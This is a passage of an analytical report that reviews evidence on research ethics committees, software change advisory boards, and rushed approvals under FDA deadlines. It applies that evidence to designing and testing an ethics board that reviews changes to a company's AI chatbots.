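| Comparison of risks with benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring of data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
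| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Reduction of risk | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |

Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues (2016), in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, give the figure for risks and benefits as 50%. They probably divided the 52 omissions by all 104 reviews, including the 13 in which the application had already made the comparison.

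These committees asked for changes to nearly every application, so they were not rubber-stamping. In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz described the discussions as thoughtful and serious but sometimes incomplete. Members spent much of their effort on the consent form and often skipped the question of whether the study was worth its risks.

A consent form is easy to criticise because every member can read it and suggest a better sentence. To compare risks with benefits, members have to judge whether the study will teach anyone anything. Lidz called this a really hard question for a committee and said that members often take the benefit for granted. Many of the changes they request are small. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* examined how 35 boards handled two studies and found that 23 of the 65 changes requested to consent documents concerned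 readability, grammar and usage.

Clear consent forms protect people, because someone who understands the risks can refuse to take part, but they don't make a dangerous study safe. An AI board could also focus on wording when it reviews the pharmacy's chat assistant. Its members might spend an hour improving the warning to customers about mistakes and never ask whether the assistant should advise on doses. The minutes would record several required changes, and an outsider who counted them would think the board was strict.

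Lidz suggested that the chair use a checklist to make sure the committee settles every criterion before moving on. He also thought trained staff could handle some matters, including consent forms, under the chair's supervision, which would leave the committee more time for safety and risk. A checklist suits this problem because the members were able to discuss risks and benefits but often did not. It would help less if they had discussed them and reached the wrong conclusion.

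Members who did not discuss a criterion in the recorded meetings may have considered it while reading and found nothing to say. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* notes that a lack of discussion may mean that a proposal is straightforward. That explanation is weaker for these recordings, because the researchers counted only criteria that the application had not dealt with adequately. The members also knew they were being recorded, so their ordinary meetings may have been less thorough.

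### Different answers to the same study

Committees that receive the same application often respond differently. Of the 19 boards that received the first study in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*, 11 asked for no changes, seven wanted changes to the consent documents and two wanted changes to the study itself, so one board must have wanted both. For the second study, eight of 16 boards wanted changes to the consent documents. In the hospital study that Patel and colleagues followed, 12 sites had to obtain signed consent from the nurses, and two could rely on verbal consent.

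The boards at the coordinating centres asked for the most changes, 19 in one study and 15 in the other. No later board asked for more than ten. The first boards may have removed the worst faults, or the later ones may have checked less carefully because another board had already approved the study. An AI company would face the same uncertainty if it sent a change to two panels in turn and told the second what the first had decided.

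When boards disagree about an application, the one that requests no changes may have missed a fault, or the others may have objected to something harmless. Planting test applications whose faults are known in advance would help to distinguish these errors.

Committees also differ widely in how often they withhold approval, partly because they count decisions differently. Tzeng, Wu and Hsu (2015), in *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review*, studied five years of applications to one hospital's board in Taiwan. The board approved 159 and did not approve 56, or 26% of those it decided. The Dutch committees rejected none of the 443 ordinary studies. But the Taiwanese figure includes applications that the board wanted to see again after revision. Dutch researchers can answer several rounds of comments before the committee decides, so a similar application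 there could end up as an approval.

The Taiwanese board withheld approval from 31% of applications by researchers at its own organisation and 12% of those from elsewhere. This is some evidence against the worry that internal boards simply favour their colleagues, but it does not prove that the board was impartial, because the organisation's own researchers may have been less experienced.

Reviews that ended without approval took 48 days on average, compared with 31 for approvals. Sending weak applications back would therefore make it harder for a board to meet a target for average speed, which would give members a reason to approve them.

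### Why the protective effect is still unknown

Research ethics committees exist to protect participants, yet few researchers have studied whether they do. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) found 198 English-language papers published from 1979 to 2014 that evaluated ethics review. Of these, 74% examined administrative processes and 52% reported what committee members thought. Only seven (4%) studied research participants. Sixteen papers discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees' decisions, but none defined these terms in a measurable way.

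Nicholls and colleagues found no controlled trial of any review procedure, randomised or otherwise, and only two studies that followed committees' work over time. One tracked the projects that a British committee approved in the 1970s and found that 43% had finished and 20% had been abandoned. These figures don't measure harm. The search relied mainly on medical databases, so it may have missed work by social scientists.

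Convenience partly explains the shortage. A researcher can get dates and membership lists from an office, whereas tracing participants is slow and expensive. Permission can also be hard to get. Nicholls and colleagues describe a team that had difficulty getting ethical approval to follow up approved trials, because the trials' investigators had not consented to let anyone read their applications.

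Researchers also lack an obvious comparison group, because the law requires approval for most research on people and hardly any similar studies go ahead without it. They could instead compare two review procedures, but serious harm is rare enough to make this difficult. Suppose that avoidable serious harm occurs in 1% of approved studies and a better procedure would halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would have to follow about 4,700 studies under each procedure, which is more than a single university could manage.

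Committees may also deter researchers from proposing unsafe studies, but the records can't show how often. An AI company can't cite these committees as proof that boards work, although this evidence doesn't show that the committees fail to protect people. Taylor and colleagues, writing six years after Nicholls and colleagues, still called measuring the quality of review "a perpetual challenge".

AI developers could test review procedures better than universities can, because they make many more changes than a university runs trials and can often detect the results within days. A company could randomly assign low-risk updates to one of two review procedures and count the faults that emerge under each. It might soon have a useful result for a common fault, such as a wrong answer about opening hours, but severe harms would still be too rare for this kind of comparison.

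### Stanford's review of harm to society

Stanford University has tried ethics review on AI research itself. American research ethics committees usually decline to review projects without human participants, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces. A project to build a better surveillance system could therefore need no ethical approval. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) created the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap, and describe it in *ESR*.

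The review has power because a large AI institute at the university does not release a grant until the researchers have completed it. Applicants submit a short statement describing the project's main risks to society, how they will reduce them and how the research design reflects this. For example, a researcher building a system to keep students from dropping out might see that it could learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep. The researcher could then commit to working with an expert on marginalised students and testing the system separately for different groups.

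The institute first decides on merit which proposals it wants to fund. A panel of academics from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and history then reads the statements. The panel may approve a proposal straight away or delay it by asking the researchers for more, and it can suggest collaborators or point out new risks. In rare cases it can recommend that the institute not fund a project, but the institute makes the final decision.

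In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It went back to the researchers at least once about every large grant and 29% of the small ones. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, possible misuse, which people the researchers had consulted, and whether the data represented everyone affected. In surveys and interviews, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again.

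The timing is a clear strength, since researchers can still change their plans easily before they collect data. The 58% is harder to interpret, because it could include both a team that abandoned a dangerous dataset and one that added a paragraph about fairness. The researchers may also have been reluctant to criticise a process run by colleagues at their own university, on which future grants would depend. Bernstein and colleagues used interviewers from outside the review and the funding programme, which should have made it easier to complain. There was also no comparison group, so some of the changes might have happened without the panel.

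Applicants can also satisfy such a requirement by listing only minor risks. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to submit a list of risks with their grant applications. Most listed relatively minor ones, such as laboratory safety. Stanford's panel can send such a list back, which is an advantage over a form that nobody questions.

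A stricter test compares the work before and after review. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, did this for papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference whose reviewers can flag ethical concerns. Of 1,857 flagged papers that were rejected or withdrawn, they traced 446 to later public versions. In 217 of these, nothing relevant had changed, and in 153 the main change was in how the work was described. Only 76, or 17%, had different methods or procedures, such as new safety tests or restricted access to data.

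The 17% and Stanford's 58% measure different things. Conference reviewers see a project when it is nearly finished and cannot require changes after rejecting it. The sample leaves out accepted papers, which researchers may have changed to win approval, and projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. Some of the unchanged papers may have needed no change, because the concern was mistaken or the safeguard already existed. Even so, the result is a reason to check what applicants do after a review as well as ask them about it.

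In the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues examined closely, researchers often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions from later versions. Nishi and colleagues recommend that researchers confidentially disclose earlier flags when resubmitting a paper, so an independent reviewer can check whether the concern remains. An AI board could attach its objections to the feature instead of the application. If a team withdrew the hospital's booking tool and proposed it again six months later under another name, the new panel would then know what the previous panel wanted fixed.

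## Records of software change boards

Software change boards are the closest comparison with measured outcomes for an ethics board inside an AI update pipeline. They review individual changes, as an AI board would, and face the same choice between risking a bad release and delaying a good one. Research ethics committees seldom learn whether the studies they approved harmed anyone, but a failed software change usually stops something from working, and staff log the failure while they repair it. There are also enough changes for analysts to compare failure rates.

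### A million changes at financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. Its *Implementing Technology Change*, published on 5 February 2021 according to Moyle, Traill and Tyndall, examined over a million changes that firms made to live systems in 2019. Each of the 23 firms in the main sample (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers) reported 18 measures, such as the number of changes of each type and the number of incidents they caused. Another four firms supplied full logs. The FCA scored firms on the number, severity and duration of the incidents their changes caused and on whether customers noticed them, then looked for what the successful firms had in common.

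| Type of change | Number in 2019 | Share that caused an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | Over 1,000,000 | 1.6% |
| Major changes | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency changes | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Change advisory boards were one of the main controls on major changes. They approved over 90% of the changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. The FCA questioned whether the boards were effective and suggested that many acted as "flight control", which presumably means that they kept releases from colliding without judging whether each was sound. The law firm Osborne Clarke calls this rubber-stamping, though a high approval rate alone doesn't prove it. The failure rate of major changes doesn't show whether the boards were effective either, because firms sent them their most complex work and nobody knows how often it would have failed without them.

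A board that set its threshold for review at major changes would see the riskiest work but miss the changes that caused most incidents. In the FCA's main count, major changes caused 2,600 of the 13,767 incidents, or 19%. Changes that firms had not classed as major caused the other 81%. (An annex gives a total of nearly 20,000 incidents, which would make the 81% share even larger.) Many of the incidents from non-major changes were probably minor, since only 14% of all incidents affected customers.

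Emergency changes failed about as often as others, even though staff had shortened some of the usual checks. This is mildly encouraging for fast-track review, but the FCA points out that an incident was often already open for the original fault, so staff may not have logged a new one when the change failed. Emergencies made up almost 20% of changes at some firms, compared with 3–5% across the sample.

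Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had better results. A small change is easier to test, and if something breaks, staff have fewer possible causes to check. But part of the improvement may come from counting failures per release. Suppose a large release has a 4% chance of causing an incident, and the firm splits it into ten parts with a 0.4% chance each. The share of releases that fail drops by nine-tenths, but the firm should expect as many incidents as before. The FCA's scores also included severity and duration, so the finding does not rest on this share alone. Firms that released often also tended to have less outdated technology, which itself made failures less likely.

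Other findings favour established procedures. Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents per change. Firms that described more of their work as DevOps, in which the people who write software also help to run it, had slightly more failures. The sample was small, so the FCA drew no firm conclusion about DevOps, and the same caution applies to its other comparisons between firms.

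Most firms did not track changes made by their suppliers. An AI board could easily miss such changes too. If the pharmacy chain rents the model behind its chat assistant, the supplier may update the model without anyone at the pharmacy submitting an application. The pharmacy would need a contract that requires advance notice, and could ask the assistant the same questions every day to check for unexpected changes in the answers.

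### The DORA surveys

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment) is a research programme that Google acquired in 2018. In its surveys, people who work with software report how often their team releases changes, how long finished code takes to reach users, how quickly the team recovers from a failure and what share of its changes fail.

Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014) reported that outside approval slowed delivery "while doing almost nothing to improve stability". The 2014 survey preceded DORA and, according to Thoughtworks, questioned over 9,200 people. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) called approval by an outside body "worse than having no change approval process at all". They linked it to slower delivery, fewer releases and slower recovery, but found no correlation with the share of changes that failed. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory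 Boards Don't Work* traces their analysis to the surveys of 2014 to 2017.

The book compared four arrangements: outside approval of every change, outside approval of only high-risk changes, review by colleagues, and no approval. According to *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, requiring outside approval for only high-risk changes had no significant correlation with performance. This is better news for an ethics board that reviews a few serious changes, although a survey can miss a small effect.

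DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019), based on almost 1,000 responses, found that respondents with a heavyweight approval process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. It found no evidence that their changes failed less often. It defined a process as heavyweight if an outside body or senior manager had to approve "significant changes", so the definition could include boards that never saw routine work. The data also supported DORA's explanation that extra approvals can backfire by slowing releases, which leads teams to bundle more changes into each one, and that these larger releases fail more often.

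The figure of 2.6 partly reflects the delay itself, because DORA grouped teams by speed as well as reliability. Changes by typical low performers took between one and six months to reach users, so a board that meets monthly could push a team towards this group even if every decision the board made was right. A company could start by explaining its existing approval steps, which may relieve some of the frustration. Respondents whose teams clearly understood the approval process were 1.8 times as likely to be in the top group.

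More recent research is mainly about software written with AI tools. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people and found that AI use was associated with faster delivery but less stable releases. It classed 17% of respondents as "constrained by process", meaning that their systems were stable but their effort went into inefficient procedures. The label covers any inefficient procedure, so the 17% does not measure the effect of change boards.

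In 2026, DORA warned that testing and change approval can become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery* (2026), an analysis of over 28 million automated workflows, found that teams were writing far more code while fewer changes reached users. CircleCI sells tools for this work, but its data come from logs, which are harder to bias than survey answers. The data suggest that the obstacles are slow testing, integration and recovery, but they don't isolate the effect of approval.

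In *How regulated organizations accelerate through smart approvals*, Fleming reports on a survey of regulated financial firms. Firms using committees drawn from several departments had delivery scores about 40–60% lower than firms with long chains of individual approvals. Fleming thinks scheduling is the likely reason and recommends asking the necessary people in parallel instead. Her employer, Octopus Deploy, sells software that can collect those approvals, and her article gives no sample size. Because the scores measure delivery, they may not reflect failures that the committees prevented.

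### Whether boards cause the poor results

DORA's 2019 respondents described their organisations at a single point in time. They heard about the survey through mailing lists, social media and acquaintances, so DORA thinks they came mostly from organisations already familiar with DevOps. Their answers are also impressions, which may depend on a team's experience. When Deutsche Bank ran the DORA survey on its own teams, it worried that experienced teams would judge themselves more harshly than beginners, according to one of its engineers in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

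Firms with unreliable software may be more likely to set up boards. DORA says that organisations often respond to release problems by adding approvals. Suppose 20 teams have a 20% failure rate and 80 teams have a 5% rate. Ten of the unreliable teams set up boards, which reduce their rate to 15%. A survey would find a 15% failure rate among teams with boards and about 7% among the rest. The boards would look harmful although they had prevented a quarter of those teams' failures. DORA adjusted for industry, organisation size and respondents' experience, but this cannot show whether the failures or the board came first.

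The claim that boards are worse than no approval at all has a similar weakness. A team with no approval process may run a small, simple product that seldom breaks, so its results are weak evidence of what would happen if a bank abolished its board.

The answer ranges in the 2019 questionnaire were also too wide to detect a useful board. Respondents chose one of six ranges for the share of their changes that failed, and the lowest was 0–15%. The FCA's averages of 1.6% for all changes and 3.8% for major ones both fall within that range, though the FCA counted failures slightly differently. If a board had halved the failure rate for major changes at a typical financial firm, the firm would still have chosen the same range.

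A large firm could settle the question by randomly sending half of its major changes to the board for review and half to a colleague of the person who wrote them. If 3.8% of changes fail under one procedure and half as many under the other, the firm needs about 1,200 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The FCA's firms averaged nearly 3,000 major changes a year, so many of them could finish the experiment within a year. Regulated firms would first have to check that the rules allow it.

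The finding about delay is easier to accept without an experiment, because waiting for a meeting delays changes at any kind of firm. Boards may still prevent failures that these surveys could not detect, but anyone who defends a board on those grounds needs evidence from its own records.

### Harm that does not cause an outage

DORA counts a change as failed if it degrades the service and staff have to fix it. Staff usually notice such a failure within minutes or hours, and the company loses money until they do. Engineers therefore already have strong reasons to prevent these failures, so a board can add less.

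Ethical harm may not appear in the same logs. Suppose a company retrains its software for ranking job applicants, and the new version ranks people over 50 lower. The software runs normally, the employers who pay for it are satisfied, and the rejected applicants never see the ranking, so the company records a successful change. It might learn of the harm a year later from a lawsuit or a journalist, after releasing many more versions.

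Even if software change boards do not reduce outages, that would not prove that ethics boards are useless. Outside reviewers might add more where the harm falls on people who neither build nor buy the product, because nobody on the team suffers if the harm goes unnoticed. But this is an argument from incentives, and neither the FCA nor DORA measured such harm. An ethics board would find it harder to improve than a software board, because it may not learn of its mistakes for months.

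### Colleagues and automated tests in place of a board

Forsgren and her co-authors recommend replacing outside approval with review by colleagues and a pipeline that detects and rejects bad changes. At the hospital with the booking chatbot, a colleague on the same team would read an engineer's edit to the instructions. The software would record the approval, run a set of tests and block the change if any failed.

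Many regulations require someone other than the author to approve a change, and a colleague can do this. DORA also suggests automatic limits that a colleague cannot override. For example, the pipeline can block any change that raises computing costs above a fixed amount. The hospital could set a similar limit on permissions, blocking any change that gives the chatbot write access to patients' records until the ethics board approves it.

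A colleague can often respond the same day and knows the system well. DORA warns that board members far removed from a change may not understand its implications. Fast review also keeps releases small. If the pharmacy had to hold a new model, a revised prompt and a looser safety filter for a monthly meeting and then released them together, its staff would not know which change to undo if complaints rose. The *2020 State of DevOps Report*, by Puppet and CircleCI, found that change management was most effective at firms with extensive automated testing and fewer manual approvals, though both publishers sell automation software.

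The main objection to peer review is that colleagues share the author's deadline, manager and assumptions. The author will probably review the colleague's work next week, which gives the colleague a reason to be lenient. The FCA found that firms relied heavily on manual testing and peer review, and described both as prone to human error. Peer review can also become a bottleneck. In the talk *AI is an Amplifier*, Harvey (2026), the head of DORA, names code review among the bottlenecks that engineering leaders need to overcome. Reading changes faster would be risky, given the possible habituation that Yu and colleagues reported.

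Colleagues on one team may also miss how their change affects another team's. DORA leaves coordination between teams to the change board, along with business trade-offs such as whether to release early at greater risk. An ethics board mostly deals with trade-offs, so it would still have a role even under DORA's proposal, though a smaller one than approving every change.

### Which ethical questions a test can settle

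An automated test compares what a system does with a standard, so it can settle an ethical question only after people have agreed on the standard and found a way to measure whether the system meets it.

| Question | Can an automated test settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the chatbot ask for confirmation before every cancellation? | Largely, for the kinds of request included in the test |
| Does it understand requests in Polish as well as in English? | Yes, once someone decides how large a gap is acceptable |
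| Does it reveal one patient's details to another? | Partly: a test can find leaks but cannot prove that there are none |
| Do lonely patients come to depend on it? | No: staff would have to follow patients for months |
| Does it make care worse for people who cannot use it? | No: they never appear in its logs |
| Should it give advice about medicines at all? | No: the answer depends on which risks are worth taking |

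Suppose the pharmacy tests two prompts. For every 10,000 questions, the old prompt sends 3,000 harmless ones to a pharmacist and gives one dangerous answer. The new prompt sends only 1,000 harmless ones but gives three dangerous answers. The tests can measure these numbers, but they can't determine whether sparing 2,000 customers a wait is worth two more dangerous answers, or whether the pharmacy may impose that risk on customers who don't know about it.

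The board could answer that question once, for example by ruling that no prompt may give more than one dangerous answer in 10,000. The pipeline could then apply the limit to every later edit without another meeting. By the rule of three, the pharmacy would need about 30,000 test questions without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that a prompt met the limit. A computer can generate that many answers overnight, but no board could read them all. Another program would have to judge which are dangerous, and pharmacists would need to check a sample of its judgements.

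The team should not control the test questions. If engineers see the same set every week, they will adjust the prompt until it passes, and it may still fail when customers word the questions differently. The board, or someone working for it, should keep part of the set secret and add new questions whenever a customer complaint reveals a danger that the tests missed.

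## Tests with planted and duplicated applications, and the effect of deadlines

Planted applications and duplicate reviews can reveal mistakes that don't appear in a board's own records. Americans have tried both methods on committees that review medical and animal research. Drug approvals add evidence about speed, because the FDA has deadlines for its reviews and some of its mistakes are discovered years later.

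### A fake device and three real committees

*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a testimony to Congress, describes a test that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, ran between January 2008 and March 2009. GAO set up a fake medical device company with a mailbox as its address and a single product, a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of products that pose a significant risk. GAO's investigators, who had no expertise in the field, put together a vague study plan from the internet, forged a CV and a medical licence for the researcher, and sent the papers to three commercial research ethics committees.

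| Committee | What it asked for | Result | What its people said about the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A consent form that a ten-year-old could read | Unanimous approval | "Probably very safe" |
| 2 | The results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan | No approval | "Awful" |
| 3 | The surgeon's diagram for recording incisions, and details of timing and place | No approval | The "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |

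The committee that approved the device had given it a full board review. Like the committees that Lidz and colleagues recorded, it paid much more attention to the consent form than to the danger. It never asked for proof of the animal tests. GAO had also claimed that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the minutes show that members took this as a reason not to assess the risk further. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance.

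ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* names the committee as Coast IRB, a Colorado company. Coast said afterwards that it had been a mistake to rely on its members' professional credentials and that it was reforming its reviews. Its chief executive testified at the congressional hearing, according to BioWorld.

The government's own checks also failed. GAO invented an ethics committee, registered it online with the health department, and named it in an application for the assurance that researchers need to receive federal money. The department approved the application. Its three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 applications a month, roughly ten per person per working day, and did not check whether the information was true. Officials told GAO that a false application would probably come to light later, when the company asked for funding. But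 people at one of the committees that rejected the device said the assurance number had made the company look credible. Each reviewer relied on a check that another had not made. An AI board runs the same risk when an application says the security team has already approved the change.

GAO advertised its fictitious committee as offering "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan for trials involving invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. Applicants who can choose their reviewer evidently find speed attractive, and Coast also advertised its speed. Kutz gives no review times for the three real committees, so it is unclear whether the committee that approved the device was also the quickest.

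Three cases can't establish how often commercial committees fail. Even in a random sample, two catches out of three would be consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, and GAO picked committees that required little initial paperwork. GAO also sent no sound study for comparison, so the two stricter committees might have asked as many questions about a sound one.

The result also depends on which fault one counts. Two committees noticed that the plan lacked evidence of safety, but none of the three questioned the forged CV or licence. A committee may read an application carefully and still not question whether it is truthful. Faunalytics' *How Ethics Committees Review Animal Research*, a summary of a review of 12 studies, reports that some committees took an applicant's credentials or earlier funding as a sign of quality and then reviewed the proposal less critically.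 Many of the 12 studies relied on what committees said about themselves.

The test best shows what a determined applicant can do. If every committee independently catches 90% of fake studies, an applicant who tries five committees still has a 41% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.9^5). An AI company with a single board avoids this problem unless teams can choose their panel or resubmit a withdrawn change when different members are on duty.

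### The same proposals before two committees

Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, studied 50 committees that review animal experiments at American institutions. They had a different committee review each of 150 proposals a second time. The two sets of decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee turned a proposal down, the other usually approved it.

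The reviewers also judged that 61% of the proposals were hard to understand, had a poor research design, or gave unconvincing reasons for the type and number of animals. This may explain part of the disagreement, because when a proposal doesn't make clear what the researcher will do, even careful committees have to guess, and they can guess differently. Standard evidence files might then improve agreement more than better reviewers would.

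The original committees may also have known things that were not in the papers, such as the researcher's experience. The strength of the finding also depends on how many refusals there were to compare. According to RAPS's *Animal Research Oversight in Need of Reform*, which reports the views of a critic named Hansen, these committees approve 98% of proposals from their own institution on average. At that rate, 150 proposals would include only three refusals, too few to measure agreement reliably. The finding is therefore better evidence that animal committees were inconsistent than that their decisions were pure chance.

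Later research has done little to settle the matter. Almost twenty years afterwards, Budda and Pritt (2020), in *Evaluating IACUCs*, found that journals still had not described well how to evaluate these committees' performance.

### Why chance agreement is damaging

A board that refuses many applications looks strict, but it protects people only if it refuses the harmful ones more often than the rest. Comparing two panels can test this. Let q be the share of changes that are harmful, s the catch rate and f the false refusal rate, and suppose that both panels have the same rates and make their mistakes independently. Each panel refuses a share r = qs + (1 − q)f of all changes. Two panels that refused this share at random would both refuse the same change r² of the time. Real panels both refuse it qs² + (1 − q)f² of the time, and the difference between the two works out as

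q × (1 − q) × (s − f)²

If some changes are harmful and others harmless, the difference is zero only when s equals f, meaning that the board refuses harmful and harmless changes at the same rate. If that rate is 20%, two such boards would agree 68% of the time by chance, even though their refusals would give the company no information about whether a change is harmful. If teams resubmitted every refused change, over 99% of harmful changes would be approved within three attempts.

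The formula also shows why the test can be too harsh. Suppose 2% of changes are harmful, and each panel of a board catches half of them but also refuses a fifth of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 changes, two panels would both refuse about 44, compared with 42 if each had refused the same number at random. No practical study could detect that difference, even though each panel stops ten of the 20 harmful changes. Each also refuses 196 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in 21 is right. When harmful changes are rare, planted cases can distinguish a weak board from a useless one much sooner than duplicate reviews can.

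### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Until 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. A law passed that year let it charge drug companies fees, on condition that it met deadlines for nine out of ten drugs. The deadline was six months for drugs that seemed much better than existing treatments and 12 months for the others, which was cut to ten months in 1997. If the FDA missed its deadlines too often, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

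Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After the law setting review deadlines took effect, an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. In the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, approval was about a twelfth as likely as in the sixth. Before the law, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in either the fourth or the eighth. For ordinary drugs, approvals clustered in the twelfth month while that was the deadline, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it. Since the peak moved with the deadline, the deadline almost certainly caused it.

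Carpenter and colleagues then followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2007. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at any other time, accounting for the disease, the company's experience, the drug's novelty and the year.

| Later event | Odds ratio for approval just before the deadline | Range consistent with the data (95%) |
|---|---|---|
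| New boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of one form or dose from sale | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 5% of other drugs later received a new boxed warning, a ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of drugs approved just before a deadline did. The ranges, calculated here from the published standard errors, are very wide because few drugs have such serious problems. Drugs approved near the deadline also had about 70% more safety alerts.

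The evidence for a decline in quality is weaker than the evidence on timing, because nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random. A drug with puzzling side effects may take longer to review and also cause more problems later, in which case rushing didn't cause those problems. Drugs approved after the deadline would help to test this explanation, because they took the longest to review. But the main comparison groups them with drugs approved early, so it can't show whether the explanation is right.

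### The FDA's objection and later studies

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn first reported the pattern in March 2008. The FDA replied that their data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter acknowledged these and published new figures, but said that the FDA's records also contained errors and that the conclusion still held. In the revised figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so a few wrong dates could change the result noticeably.

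Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), among them two of the FDA officials who had disputed the 2008 study, raise a different objection in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. They found that, apart from priority review and an existing boxed warning, the easily measured facts in a drug's review generally did not predict later safety problems. If the problems could not have been foreseen, more time would not have prevented them. But a reviewer with another month might notice something the study did not measure, or might write a clearer warning about a known risk.

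*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. This does not contradict Carpenter and colleagues, who compared drugs approved while deadlines were in force. The fees also paid for more reviewers, who could have improved most reviews even as the rush before deadlines made some worse.

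Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports the same link in other data, covering 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third had a safety event during a typical follow-up of almost 12 years, and the rate was higher for drugs approved close to a deadline. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so there is little data on the worst outcomes.

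Regulators also seem to rush approvals before informal deadlines, such as holidays and the end of the year. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15% of American drug approvals came in December, compared with about 8.5% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. In a group of European and Asian regulators, the figure was 21%. Approvals rose before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

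Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than others, and the excess was larger in years when December was especially busy. Cohen and colleagues checked other explanations and found that December drugs were no more novel than others. Companies also did not seem to time risky applications for a lax December review, because drugs due for a decision in December had no more reports than the rest. However, the number of reports depends on how many people take a drug as well as on how dangerous it is. The American results held when Cohen and colleagues allowed for the size of the market, but market size is only a rough measure of how many people take a drug.

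### What this means for a 72-hour limit

These studies concern reviews that last months, so applying them to China's 72-hour limit for emergency ethics review is a guess. The incentives are similar, though. A missed deadline is obvious at once, but a bad approval may take a year to be discovered, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the rush. If the company counts only late decisions, members have a reason to decide at hour 71 even if they haven't finished reading.

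Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines do the most harm to tasks left until the end of a review. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines led them to rush drug labels, which tell doctors about a drug's dangers and are usually settled last. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an outside advisory committee, though the evidence that this was worst just before the deadline was uncertain. An AI board might likewise reach a sensible decision about a chatbot but have too little time left to write the limits on its use. The applicant could draft those limits before the review period begins, so that members can spend the last few hours correcting them.

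A company can check its own board for this effect by recording how much time was left at each decision and comparing the faults later found in early and last-minute approvals. Publishing only the average decision time would hide the problem, because the average would still meet the target if 60% of approvals came in the last six hours.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a regulator could either limit the number of approvals in any month to twice the recent average or review approvals from busy periods again before they take effect. A monthly limit would be dangerous for emergency repairs because those over the limit may be as urgent as those within it. A second review suits them better, provided the repair can go live in the meantime. Cohen and colleagues also caution that faster approval may help more patients than it harms, and their data do not include the benefits.

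### A test for an AI board

Planted changes would let a company study mistakes and deadlines together. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are invented for illustration.

An auditor outside both the board and the product teams prepares pairs of applications. One describes a harmless change, and the other is identical except for a single fault. Different panels receive the two versions. If panels stop the faulty versions but pass the harmless ones, they have noticed the faults, whereas panels that object to everything will stop both. GAO's test lacked this comparison.

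The faults should differ in kind, as in these examples.

| Planted fault | Example | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | The application mentions a safety test but does not include the results | The board asks for the results before deciding |
| False statement | The application claims that the security team has approved the change | Somebody asks the security team |
| Old evidence | The tests used last month's model | The board asks for new tests |
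| Harm to outsiders | Software that ranks job applicants pleases employers but puts older people lower | The board asks how rankings differ by age |
| Change in small steps | The last of four updates lets a chatbot cancel appointments by itself | The board compares it with the last version it reviewed |

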